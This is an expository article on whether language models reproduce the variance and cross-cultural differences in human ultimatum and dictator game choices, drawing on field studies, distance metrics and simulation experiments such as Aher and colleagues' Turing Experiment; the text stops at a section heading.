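# Do language models reproduce the spread and cultural variation of human choices in economic games?

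## The games, the models and what pure imitation predicts

Economic games are experiments in which people make simple decisions about money under fixed rules. Two of the most widely used, the ultimatum game and the dictator game, are about dividing a sum between two people. Economists and anthropologists have run them in university laboratories, online, and in villages of foragers and herders. Some people give half, some keep nearly everything, and the typical offer varies from one society to another.

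Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of text, mostly written by people. Researchers have begun to give them the same games, partly to study the models and partly because a model that answered as people do could replace some human subjects, who cost far more to recruit. The simplest account of a model's behavior is pure imitation, in which it makes each choice as often as people do in the situation described and later training adds nothing. If this is right, a model's answers over many runs should vary as widely as people's do. They should also shift when the prompt (the text a user gives the model) places the player in a different culture.

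### The rules of the games

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests splitting a sum p into x for the proposer and y for a responder, so that x + y = p. If the responder accepts (δ = 1), each receives the proposed amount; if the responder rejects the offer (δ = 0), both get nothing. The payoffs are therefore δx and δy, in the notation of *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013).

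A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, and a proposer who expected this would offer the smallest amount possible. But any division can be an equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy, if the responder would refuse anything less. Game theory predicts the smallest offer only if such refusals are ruled out because a responder who cared only about money would not carry them out. Most human proposers offer far more than the minimum, with averages typically between 40 and 50% of the sum, and many responders reject low offers.

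In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other has no say. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) has language models play this game with pots of $5 to $15. It gives the usual interpretation that, because the recipient cannot reject or punish, differences in giving reflect altruism, fairness norms or concern for one's self-image rather than bargaining. In the ultimatum game, where the recipient can reject the offer, offers also reflect the fear of rejection.

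In the ordinary procedure, each responder sees and answers one offer. Very low offers are rare, so the experimenter learns little about how people respond to them. With the strategy method, each responder states in advance a response to every possible offer, and the actual offer determines which response counts. Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, trace the idea to a 1967 article by Reinhard Selten. They illustrate its advantage with a game in which only five of 66 first movers passed the decision on, so the strategy method yielded 66 observations instead of the five that direct responses would have given. In a shorter version, responders state only their acceptance threshold, the smallest offer they would accept. This assumes that anyone who accepts 30 would also accept 40, which is true of most people, although Güth and Kocher note that a few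 reject offers above half.

Responders can behave differently when they state a plan in advance (the strategy method) than when they react to an actual offer (the direct-response method). Of the 29 comparisons that Brandts and Charness collected, 16 found no difference between the methods, four found a difference and nine were mixed. But punishment was substantially lower with the strategy method, and rejecting a low offer is a form of punishment. In one of the games they survey, 42% of responders punished a selfish move after it happened, but none did when they had to decide beforehand. The effect of the method is still disputed. *Strategy vs. direct-response method*, an online experiment with over 8,000 participants, found no apparent effect on second movers' preferences in a small ultimatum game, while *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method II* argues from theory that the bias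 can be severe.

With a language model, a researcher can combine the two methods by presenting each offer from 0 to 100 in a fresh conversation and assembling the direct responses into a complete schedule. Because each response is a separate draw, the schedule may not be one that any single consistent responder would give.

### From a prompt to a distribution of offers

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or numbers. Given a prompt, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The program draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a typical dictator game prompt, in which the model is a decision maker paired with another player, has $100 to divide, and must output only an integer, the amount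 it gives away. The probabilities of the tokens that follow this prompt form a distribution over gifts.

In a hypothetical population of proposers, each has 100 to divide. Half offer 50, a quarter offer 40, 15% offer 30 and 10% offer 10. A model that imitated them perfectly would assign these offers probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10.

How much of that spread appears in the model's answers depends on a setting called the temperature, T. The program divides the scores by T before converting them to probabilities, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At T = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. At T = 0.5, the four offers have probabilities of about 0.72, 0.18, 0.07 and 0.03, and as T approaches zero, the probability of answering 50 approaches 1. Lowering the temperature can therefore make even a perfect imitator's answers vary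 less than the human choices it imitates, so only results at or near T = 1 test imitation directly.

Researchers can recover the distribution by asking a model the same question many times or by reading its probabilities directly. Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, put each game to each model 50 times. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, read the probabilities directly. They divide the probability of a word such as "accept" by the total probability of all the permitted decision words, and drop comparisons in which a model puts less than 80% of its probability on those words, because the ratio then means little. Direct reading involves no sampling noise. It works better for models that answer at once than for models that write out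 their reasoning first, because a reasoning model's offer depends on which line of reasoning was sampled.

Sampling noise is unlikely to explain narrow answers. If a model chose offers with the same probabilities as the invented population, the chance that 50 independent answers would all be offers of 50 is about one in a quadrillion. Even the rare offer of 10 would be missing from only about one in 200 sets of 50 answers.

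### Why text prediction should preserve the spread

Developers first train a model only to predict text, and at this stage it is a base model. The training score is the log loss, or cross-entropy: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next. Suppose that one context occurs many times in the training text, that offer k follows it in a fraction p_k of cases, and that the model assigns this offer the probability q_k. The average loss is

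L(q) = −Σ p_k log q_k = H(p) + D(p‖q).

The first term, H(p), is the entropy of the data, which does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between p and q. It is never negative and equals zero only when the two are the same. So the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data.

For the invented population, a model whose probabilities match the frequencies of the offers has an average loss of 1.21 (in natural logarithms). A model that spreads its probability evenly over the four offers has a loss of 1.39. One that puts 0.97 on the most common offer and 0.01 on each of the others has a much higher loss, 2.32, because half the time the true answer is an offer to which it gave a probability of only 0.01. The logarithmic score matters because if training counted only correct guesses, the best policy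 would be to predict 50 every time. That is right in half of all cases, while guessing in proportion to the frequencies is right in about a third.

This result describes an ideal model. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) states it as a formal proposition and adds that limited data, imperfect optimisation and limited network capacity keep real models from reaching the optimum. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) draws the practical conclusion that a model's output probabilities should reflect the frequencies in its training data, provided that the data represent the task. Post-training, which uses other objectives to turn a base model into an assistant, can also move the probabilities away from those frequencies.

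### Kinds of people, and what naming a culture should do

Almost no prompt in an experiment occurs word for word in the training text, so a model has to generalise from text by many different writers. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that a model does so by inferring properties of the agent likely to have produced the context, and that these inferences then shape the continuation. In the case of the games the idea takes the form of a mixture over kinds of people c:

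p(offer | prompt) = Σ_c p(c | prompt) × p(offer | c).

The first factor is the probability of each kind of person given the prompt, and the second is how that kind of person plays. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) derives the same formula for next-token prediction in general, assuming that the prompt affects the answer only through c. For an economic game, this means keeping the rules fixed and varying the description of the player.

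Suppose the invented population is half equal splitters and half hard bargainers. Equal splitters offer 50 with probability 0.8 and 40 with probability 0.2. Hard bargainers offer 50, 40, 30 and 10 with probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. Together they give exactly the frequencies above, with an average offer of 40.5. If the prompt names a society in which nine people in ten are hard bargainers, the probability of an offer of 50 falls from 0.50 to 0.26 and the average offer falls to 34.5. Only the weights on the two kinds have changed, not how either kind behaves. Pure imitation therefore predicts cultural differences as well as spread, because both come from the same weighted sum.

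*SoK* (2023), a review of memorisation in language models, cites a proof that, under certain technical conditions, a long enough prompt can make a model behave like any one component of its mixture. It suggests that, in practice, asking the model to answer in the style of a named person might be enough.

The formula also limits what we can conclude from narrow answers. A persona is a description, placed in the prompt, of a person for the model to answer as. It ought to reduce the spread if it determines what kind of player the person is. In the invented population, the standard deviation of offers is 12.4 overall but only 4 among the equal splitters. People who share a name, an age and a country still play differently, so most of the human spread should remain when a persona gives only those details. Twenty answers should resemble twenty people only if they come from separate conversations.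 Within one conversation, the first answer is evidence about c, so later answers should resemble the same person deciding again.

### Three things a model might imitate

By the log-loss argument, a base model should match the frequencies in its training text, which may differ from those in the laboratory. Experimenters keep individual decisions mostly in data files, while prose about the games consists of papers, textbooks, commentary and advice on how to be fair. A model could imitate the players' decisions, the prose about the games or, after post-training, the assistant itself, and each leads to different expectations about its choices.

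| Object of imitation | Average | Spread | Cultural differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The choices of subjects (pure imitation) | The human average | As wide as among people | Offers and acceptance thresholds shift as they do between real societies |
| What people write about the games | Close to the figures that writers repeat, such as an equal split | Narrow, or a few sharp peaks | Present for societies that writers have described, probably in simplified form; weak elsewhere |
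| One consistent assistant character | Whatever that character treats as fair | Narrow | Slight, unless the prompt asks for another character |

Much has been written about these games. In 2013 Güth and Kocher counted more than 24,000 results for "ultimatum bargaining" on Google Scholar. A textbook is likely to report that the most common offer is half and that theory predicts an offer of almost nothing, but it will not contain a separate sentence for each student who offered 30. A model with the lowest possible log loss on such text would return 50 far more often than people do, and occasionally the theoretical minimum. Its answers would match the text perfectly but vary less than people's choices. Moral advice would also narrow the answers, since it concerns what people ought to give. Shapira and colleagues base their study on this distinction between normative and descriptive accounts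 of behaviour. They also separate playing a game from predicting how people play it. A prompt can call for either, depending on its wording, because "How much do you give?" belongs to a different kind of text from "How much did the participant give?"

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) describes the assistant as the persona that post-training mainly shapes. In the mixture, post-training would push p(c | prompt) close to 1 for a single character c. Any remaining variation would come from that character choosing among nearby offers. A prompt that names a Peruvian farmer might then produce the assistant's idea of how such a farmer plays, which could differ from how the assistant itself plays without resembling how any real farmer does.

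*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) distinguishes three ways to view a language model: as a single representative agent whose answers correspond to the most common human response, as a whole population from which each answer is a random draw, and as a collection of identities that suitable prompts bring out. Pure imitation corresponds to the population when the prompt doesn't describe the player, and to the collection of identities when it does. The representative agent is not a form of pure imitation, because it leaves out the spread of human choices.

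No single experiment is likely to settle what a model imitates, but some distinguish the possibilities better than others. A base model has not been trained as an assistant, so narrow answers from one would suggest that the cause is the text or imperfect learning. If a game has unfamiliar rules or sums, a model has less to repeat from the literature.

### Measuring the distance between two sets of choices

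A comparison of averages cannot test any of this, since a model that offered 40.5 every time would match the invented population's average exactly and have no spread at all. Many studies therefore use the Wasserstein distance, the average distance over which one has to move probability to turn one distribution of choices into another. Saxena and colleagues define it through the cumulative distributions U and V, which give the share of choices at or below each amount x:

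W = ∫ |U(x) − V(x)| dx.

If a model always offers 50, matching the invented population means moving a quarter of the model's probability by 10 points, 15% by 20 points and 10% by 40 points. The total is 2.5 + 3 + 4 = 9.5 points, even though the model always picks the most common human choice. Every fixed offer from 40 to 50 is exactly 9.5 points away, and all other fixed offers are further.

Such a model scores well on a different measure, the Turing win rate, which is how often a model's choice is more common among humans than the choice of a randomly drawn human. The model that always offers 50 wins whenever the human offered something else, which is half the time. A human drawn at random from the same population wins only about 33% of the time, so the model is rated as more humanlike than actual people. Saxena and colleagues point out that the test rewards this concentration on the most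 common answer.

The Wasserstein distance also has a weakness, which is that random choices can score well on it. A model that chose among the four offers with equal probability would be 8 points from the invented population, closer than the one that always offers 50, even though it has learned nothing about which offers people prefer. Saxena and colleagues found that uniform random choice was also a strong baseline on real game data, in part because human choices are sometimes close to uniform.

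For amounts of money, the Wasserstein distance still has a clear advantage over the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which treats the options as unrelated categories. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) explains that the Wasserstein distance counts a miss by one unit as smaller than a miss by ten. The paper also splits the gap into a mismatch of averages and a mismatch of dispersion, which separates errors that the total distance combines. For example, a model that always offers 50 and one that always offers 40 are equally far from the invented population, but the first model's average is 9.5 points too high, while the second's is off by half a point and its error is almost entirely a lack of spread.

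Studies don't all report distance in the same units. Researchers often divide it by its largest possible value, which turns 9.5 points out of 100 into 0.095. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) divides by 9 on a ten-point survey scale. Even then, as *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) objects, a reader can't judge from the number alone whether a gap is large. Human samples are noisy too, and 15 respondents give a much less stable distribution than 350. A reasonable benchmark is the distance between two random halves of the same human sample, which is rarely zero.

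## How much people differ, within and between societies

Experimenters have collected many different distributions of human choices that a language model could imitate. Students in one laboratory choose differently from each other and from other adults in their country, and the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon play the ultimatum game differently from both groups.

### Giving within one population

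The dictator game shows individual differences most clearly, because dictators don't have to worry about rejection. Engel (2011) pooled more than a hundred published experiments in *Dictator games* and found that dictators gave away 28% of the sum on average. About 36% gave nothing, about 17% gave exactly half and about 5% gave everything. The average therefore falls between the peaks at nothing and half, and describes few people well. If a model always gave 28 out of 100, its Wasserstein distance from these people would be at least 17 points, counting only those who gave nothing, half or everything.

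These figures depend on who plays. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective*, note that non-student adults in industrialised societies give more than students do. Their average gifts range from 40 to 50%, and the most common gift is half. Students also make up most of the players in the classroom data that Mei and co-authors later compared with chatbots.

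The rules of the game also affect giving. Zhang and Ortmann (2014) reanalysed the data and found Engel's results robust with one important exception: dictators give less when they can also take money from the recipient. Grech and co-authors distinguish three procedures that are all called the dictator game. In the standard one, half of the subjects are dictators. In another, everyone gives and receives at the same time, and in a third, everyone decides but the experimenter carries out only half of the decisions. Giving appears to depend on the procedure, which has probably confounded earlier comparisons. If a prompt leaves out such details, there is therefore no single correct human distribution to compare the model's answers with.

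Demographic details explain little of the spread. In *Are Women More Generous Than Men?*, Bilén, Dreber and Johannesson (2020) collected 15,016 individual decisions from 53 studies and found that women gave 4 percentage points more than men on average. That difference is 0.16 standard deviations (Cohen's d), so the standard deviation of giving must be about 25 points. With equal numbers of men and women, sex would account for less than 1% of the variance.

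### Stable differences between people

A wide distribution could come from people who each choose erratically, or from people who consistently want different things. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, tested this by having 174 Swiss students make a long series of choices between two ways of dividing money, with 160 of them returning for a second session. If we leave out reciprocity (rewarding kindness and punishing unkindness), their model of each student's preferences is

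U = (1 − w) × own payoff + w × other's payoff,

where the weight w takes one value when the student is ahead of the other player and another when behind. Someone with a positive weight will give up as much as w/(1 − w) dollars to raise the other's payoff by one dollar.

The researchers then fitted a finite mixture model, which estimates the preferences of each type, its share of the population and the probability that each student belongs to it. They had to choose the number of types but didn't specify in advance what any type would be like. Three types gave the clearest classification:

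- Moderate altruists, about half of the students, would pay 15 cents to give the other player a dollar when ahead and 7 cents when behind.
- Strong altruists, 35 to 40%, would pay 86 cents when ahead, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.46, and 19 cents when behind.
- Behindness-averse students, about 10%, would pay to reduce the other player's income when behind, and showed no significant willingness to raise it when ahead.

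The method found no purely selfish type, although simulations showed that it would have found one if it existed. Between sessions, 76% of the students kept the same type, so lasting differences between people account for much of the spread.

Bruhin and colleagues also fitted one set of preferences to everyone, like the representative agent in economic theory. This average person would pay 33 cents to give the other player a dollar when ahead, which is between the amounts for the two altruistic types. The average person has no motive to reduce anyone's payoff, yet up to 20% of the students did so in some situations. Under this model, those choices can only be random errors. In the ultimatum game, such a minority can change what everyone does, because a selfish proposer has reason to make fair offers if enough responders would reject unfair ones. A language model that reproduced the average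 person could therefore make reasonable offers but fail to reproduce the responders who reject unfair ones.

The mix of types differs in the wider population. Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023), in *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*, studied 1,731 people broadly representative of French- and German-speaking Switzerland. They grouped people by their choices, without assuming a utility function, and again found three types. But the largest group, 45 to 53% of people depending on the dataset, was averse to inequality and would pay both to help those worse off and to reduce the income of those better off. Altruists made up 30 to 42%, and 10 to 24% were predominantly selfish. Different tasks and statistical methods may explain some of the contrast with the students. Age and education probably matter too, since Bruhin and colleagues cite earlier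 work in which young and highly educated people were less averse to inequality.

Even a detailed account of someone's preferences leaves many choices unexplained. When Fehr and colleagues estimated each person's preferences separately, they correctly predicted only 68 to 70% of that person's choices in new situations. The three-type model predicted choices about as well. Some of the errors must come from the simplicity of the utility function and some from people's own inconsistency, so even a persona that captured someone's preferences perfectly should give somewhat different answers in separate conversations.

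### Student bargainers in different countries

Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues (1991) ran the ultimatum game with 27 to 30 pairs of students in each of four cities: Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh and Tokyo. The students played ten rounds against changing partners. By the last round, offers were lower in Jerusalem and Tokyo than in Ljubljana and Pittsburgh, where half was still the most common offer. The lower offers were not rejected more often, because responders in Jerusalem and Tokyo were more willing to accept a given low offer. Roth and colleagues concluded that the groups differed in what they regarded as a reasonable offer, since tougher bargaining against similar responders should have led to more rejections. In a market game, where several buyers competed for one object, behavior converged to the theoretical prediction in all four cities.

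A later meta-analysis only partly supports these findings. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2004) combined 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40% on average, and responders rejected 16% of offers. Responders differed between geographical regions, but proposers did not. With one exception, established measures of national culture could not explain the differences.

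The meta-analysis also found that larger sums led to smaller proportional offers and fewer rejections. Responders were less willing to accept an offer under the strategy method, whereas Brandts and Charness found less punishment under that method. Brandts and Charness's evidence is stronger because they collected direct comparisons of the two methods, while Oosterbeek and co-authors compared separate studies that differed in many ways. The meta-analysis suggests that when a language model plays as students from different countries, its acceptance thresholds should vary more than its offers. An experiment that records only offers could easily miss this variation.

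### Fifteen small-scale societies

Students everywhere have much in common, which may hide larger differences between cultures. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reported games that 12 field researchers ran in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders or small farmers, across 12 countries. The sum to be divided was worth one or two days' wages, most subjects did not know whom they were playing with, and the researchers excluded anyone who did not appear to understand the game.

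Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, compared with about 44% in industrial societies. The table gives results for some of the groups.

| Group | Average offer | Most common offers | Offers rejected | Offers of 20% or less rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 15% and 25% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |
| Hadza, small camps (Tanzania) | 27% | 20% | 8 of 29 | 5 of 16 |
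| Tsimané (Bolivia) | 37% | 50%, 30% and 25% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 40% | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
| Hadza, large camp (Tanzania) | 40% | 50% | 5 of 26 | 4 of 5 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43% | 30% | 8 of 30 | 1 of 1 |
| Orma (Kenya) | 44% | 50% | 2 of 56 | No such offers |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 51% | 50% and 40% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 8 |
| Lamalera (Indonesia) | 58% | 50% | Unclear | Unclear |

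The Lamalera rejection rate is unclear because the published table lists it as zero next to counts of 3 in 8 and 4 in 20. Some of the rejected offers were also low ones that the experimenter made up to see how responders would react.

Responders' decisions varied at least as much as offers. In industrial societies, responders reject offers below 20% about half the time. The Machiguenga rejected only one of 21 offers, although more than three quarters of the offers were below 30%. The Hadza rejected 43% of offers of 20% or less. The Au and Gnau also rejected offers above half, about as often as they rejected low ones. A single acceptance threshold cannot describe a responder who rejects 20% and 70% but accepts 50%, so a simulation that records only the smallest acceptable offer could not reproduce this behavior, even if the model had learned about it.

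We also can't infer a society's offers from its rejections. The Tsimané accepted all 70 offers, so a proposer who knew this and cared only about money would have offered almost nothing. Yet offers of half the money were among the most common. In every group except the Hadza, the average offer was higher than the one Henrich and colleagues estimated would earn proposers the most. A language model that used the risk of rejection to find the most profitable offer would therefore offer less than people do on average in most of these societies.

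The few dictator games in the study show that societies also differ in the shape of the distribution. Students most often give nothing, with a second peak at half. Orma offers peaked at half, with a smaller peak at 20%. Hadza dictators most often gave 10%, though zero and half were also common. Every Tsimané dictator gave something, and the average was 32%. In *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025) simulated six societies with a language model, but only the Orma, Hadza and Tsimané have human dictator data.

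### Markets, gifts and punishment

To explain the differences in offers, Henrich and colleagues ranked the societies on market integration (how much people rely on buying and selling in daily life) and the payoff to cooperation (how much a household gains from working with people outside the family). The Machiguenga and Tsimané ranked lowest on cooperation because their families produce almost everything for themselves. In Lamalera, by contrast, a whaling canoe needs a crew of a dozen or more, who then have to divide the catch. Offers rose with both measures, which together explained 68% of the variance in the societies' average offers.

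Sex, age and relative wealth did not significantly predict what individuals offered. The group someone belonged to mattered more in these data, which is a difficulty for simulations that build personas from demographic details.

Henrich and colleagues suggest that players responded to an unfamiliar game as they would to a similar situation in their own lives. Among the Au and Gnau, people who accept a gift must repay it when the giver chooses, and a large gift makes the recipient subordinate, so a generous offer from a stranger may be worth refusing. Many Hadza hunters are reluctant to share meat and do so because they fear gossip and exclusion, which fits the Hadza's low offers and frequent rejections. In a public goods game, players contribute to a common pot that the experimenter enlarges and shares out. The Orma called this game *harambee*, after the village collections that pay for schools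 and roads, and contributed 58% of their money.

These explanations came after the results, and an ethnographer who knows a society well could probably find a custom to match almost any pattern of play. The Orma example is stronger because the players themselves named the custom. If this kind of explanation is right, a language model would need more than a society's average offer to imitate it. The model would also need information about which local practice the game resembles and how people behave in that practice.

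Two later studies by Henrich and colleagues addressed weaknesses in this evidence. One, *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (2006), used the strategy method with adults from 15 populations because low offers had been rare in the first study. It also added a game in which a third person could give up some money to fine a dictator. In every population, people punished more as the division became more unequal, but the amount of punishment varied greatly between populations. Those that punished more also gave more in the dictator game.

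*Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010) replaced the researchers' rankings of market integration with a direct measure, the share of its calories that a household buys rather than grows, hunts or gathers. Offers were again fairer where market integration was higher. Members of a world religion also made fairer offers, though not on every measure, and people in larger communities punished more. The association with markets therefore doesn't depend on the original rankings. It is still only a correlation, and people who already deal fairly with strangers may find it easier to trade with them.

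According to an essay published by Evonomics, these games measure norms for brief dealings involving cash. People who make low offers and accept whatever they receive are favouring their families and local networks over strangers, so their low offers do not show that they are ungenerous. A language model that made a Machiguenga persona selfish in general might match the average offer for the wrong reason, and would then predict the wrong offers in a game between relatives.

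### Samples, stakes and protocols

Differences between small samples can arise by chance, and some of these groups had only about 20 pairs. Henrich and colleagues replied in 2005 that their samples averaged 38 pairs, compared with 29 in the four-city study, and that smaller samples were not significantly further from the overall average. A rough calculation also indicates that most of the differences in offers are probably real. The 18 group averages in the 2001 table have a standard deviation of about 8 points, or a variance of about 62. If individual offers within each group had a standard deviation of 15 points, chance alone would produce a variance of about 6 with 38 pairs per group, or 11 with 20. Rejection rates are much less certain, since several are based on fewer than ten low offers.

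The explanation based on markets and cooperation depends on fewer observations, because each society counts only once. Henrich and colleagues tested it by giving less weight to small samples and by swapping neighbouring societies in the rankings, and both associations held. Cooperation had the stronger association, with a standardised coefficient of 0.61 in the weighted analysis, compared with 0.41 for market integration, when each was tested separately.

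Stake size could also matter, since the meta-analysis found that people offered a smaller share of larger sums, and a day's wage is more than many students play for. Among the small-scale societies, stake size did not significantly predict individual offers, but this is a weak test because the researchers deliberately kept the stakes similar. That similarity makes stake size an unlikely explanation for the gap between the Machiguenga and the Lamalera.

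Differences in procedure are harder to rule out when several researchers work in different languages, but the teams used identical protocols and found no experimenter effects where they could test for them. Subjects might also have suspected that their neighbours would learn what they had done, though in many of the societies later conversations convinced the researchers that they had not.

Henrich and colleagues add that procedure should matter more in dictator games than in ultimatum games, where the risk of rejection narrows the range of sensible offers. Wording can still change ultimatum offers. In one experiment they cite, players offered less when the instructions described a seller naming a price to a buyer. For a language model, the prompt is the whole procedure, so a fair comparison has to use the wording the human players heard and name their society.

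### How much of the variation lies between societies

The law of total variance connects the differences between individuals with those between societies. If X is a person's choice and G is the group that person belongs to, then

Var(X) = E[Var(X | G)] + Var(E[X | G]).

The total variance equals the average variance within groups plus the variance of the group averages, with each group weighted by its share of the population. The groups can be countries, villages or types of people.

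In the invented population of proposers from the previous section, equal splitters offered 48 on average with a variance of 16, while hard bargainers offered 33 with a variance of 181. The two types were equally common, so the average variance within them is 98.5. Each type's average is 7.5 points from the overall average of 40.5, which adds 7.5 squared, or 56.25. The total variance is 154.75, which gives the standard deviation of 12.4 reported earlier. Differences between the types account for 36% of the variance.

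The 2001 table does not report how widely offers varied within each small-scale society. If the standard deviation was 15 points, the same guess as before, the variance within societies is 225 and the variance between them is about 62, or 22% of the total. Markets and cooperation explained 68% of the variance between societies, but that is only about 15% of the total variance among individuals.

Differences between whole countries account for an even smaller share of the variance. Falk and co-authors (2018) used the Global Preference Survey to measure six economic preferences among 80,000 people in 76 countries. The survey measures altruism by asking people how much of a hypothetical windfall they would donate and how willing they are to give to good causes. Differences between countries accounted for about 12% of the variance in altruism and about 7% in negative reciprocity (the willingness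 to punish unfair treatment), and the rest was within countries.

Those percentages probably understate the role of countries. Careless or inconsistent answers add to the variance within a country but largely cancel out in its average. If a third of the total variance in altruism were noise of this kind, the share of variance between countries would rise from 12% to 18%. The percentages also come from survey answers rather than choices in games, and national samples hardly represent groups such as the Hadza. Even so, most of the variation would remain within countries under any plausible correction.

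Differences between countries account for 12% of the variance in altruism, so two people from the same country differ about 94% as much, in root-mean-square terms, as two people drawn from the whole sample. Adding a nationality to a prompt should therefore barely narrow a model's answers. If a model got every national average right but gave everyone in a country the same answer, the standard deviation of its answers across the whole sample would be about 35% of the human figure.

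## Simulated responders identified by name

Some of the earliest evidence for imitation comes from simulated responders in the ultimatum game. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) described the game to five of OpenAI's language models, varied the players' names and the offer, and calculated how likely the named responder was to accept. With one of the five models, simulated responders accepted offers at roughly the rates people do. The models date from 2022 and are several generations behind those in use now.

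### From one imitated person to a sample

Aher and colleagues proposed the Turing Experiment, in which a model has to simulate a whole sample of participants in a study. In Alan Turing's imitation game, by contrast, a machine tries to convince a judge in conversation that it is a person. It can succeed by imitating one character, which reveals little about how many kinds of people it could imitate. In a Turing Experiment, a program supplies the participants' details and the experimental conditions, and the model completes a written record of the experiment. Researchers can then compare the simulated results with human ones. The model's training data should not include data from the original experiment, because the model might repeat them, but this is hard to guarantee when someone else trained the model on a huge collection of text.

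In the ultimatum version, the proposer had $10 to split and could offer any whole-dollar amount from $0 to $10. Each prompt told a short third-person story that stopped just before saying whether the responder accepted or rejected the offer. For example, Mr. Wagner has $10 to split with Ms. Huang and offers her $4. The model therefore had to predict a participant's decision, which is closer to pure imitation than asking an assistant what it would do itself.

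To vary the participants, the researchers took 500 surnames from the 2010 US census, 100 for each of five racial groups. At least 90% of the people with each surname had reported belonging to that group. Adding "Mr." or "Ms." gave 1,000 names, which the researchers combined into 10,000 pairs of proposer and responder. They tested each pair with every offer, which took 110,000 prompts per model. Using the same number of surnames for each group made the sample varied, but not representative of Americans or of the students who play in most human experiments.

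The researchers read acceptance directly from the model's probabilities at temperature 1, as Shapira and colleagues did later. The combined probability of the two permitted words, "accept" and "reject", which they call the validity rate, was 99.5% for the largest model. They recommend rewording a prompt until this rate is close to 100% before looking at the decisions, so that nobody chooses a wording because it gives the desired result.

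### Acceptance at each offer

With the largest model, text-davinci-002, simulated responders almost always accepted offers of half or more of the money and rarely accepted $0 or $1. The four smaller models' responses barely changed with the offer. Two models accepted nearly every offer, one rejected nearly every offer, and the fourth accepted an offer of nothing 60% of the time on average. These flat curves serve as a control, showing that the wording of the prompt alone does not produce the human pattern.

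The human data in this comparison are less detailed than the simulated data, consisting of summary findings from two textbook chapters. Aher and colleagues describe agreement between the two for offers at both ends of the scale. A model that rejected every offer below $3 and accepted all others would also agree with people at both ends. People disagree most about the offers in between, so those offers matter more for a test of spread. At $2, simulated pairs of a man and a woman accepted 40% of the time on average, which is not far from the figure of about half for low offers in industrial societies.

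The model could also have learned the result from its training data, which Aher and colleagues acknowledge almost certainly described the classic experiments. They tested new variants of their other three studies but not of the ultimatum game. One of those studies simulated Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an experimenter orders participants to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks. In the simulation, 75 of 100 participants obeyed to the end, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40. In a new scenario about submerging a drowsy driver in water, 75 again continued after the victim had stopped responding. This suggests that the model was not just repeating a known result, although the new scenario has much the same structure as the old one.

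Later evidence makes recall more plausible for the ultimatum game. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), GPT-4 sometimes referred explicitly to the ultimatum game in its written reasoning. It followed the rational strategy in the standard game but did not fully apply it when a third turn was added.

### Whether a name is an individual

Aher and colleagues also tested whether names had a consistent effect across offers, such as whether a Ms. Huang who was more likely than average to accept $2 from Mr. Wagner was also more likely to accept $3. They correlated the acceptance probabilities of the 10,000 name pairs across offers. The correlations were above 0.9 among offers of $1 to $4 and among offers of $6 to $9, and none was negative. They took this as support for using names to simulate different individuals, an approach that Liang classes as treating the model as a collection of identities.

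A high correlation shows that names shift the answers in a consistent direction, but not by how much. Nearly all simulated responders accepted offers of $6 to $9, so the differences behind those correlations must be small. The titles alone could also produce most of the consistency. At $2, men accepted a woman's offer 60% of the time and women accepted a man's offer 20% of the time, with same-sex pairs in between. Suppose that same-sex pairs accepted 40% of the time, that the pattern was similar at $3, and that surnames added only random variation with a standard deviation of 4 points, independent between the two offers. The correlation between the two offers would still be about 0.93, even though no surname had a consistent effect.

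It is also unclear what a name should stand for. The reading most favourable to imitation is the mixture account, in which "Ms. Huang" describes many thousands of women and each sampled answer represents one of them. A 40% chance of accepting $2 then means that 40% of such women would accept it. Because the decision is yes or no, that percentage fully describes the distribution of choices at that offer. A curve that rises gradually could reflect a population with different acceptance thresholds, but identical simulated responders who each chose at random with those probabilities would produce the same average curve.

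To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to give the same simulated responder several offers in one conversation and check whether it accepts those above some threshold and rejects those below it, as most people do. Aher and colleagues presented each offer in a separate prompt.

### The effect of titles, and what people do

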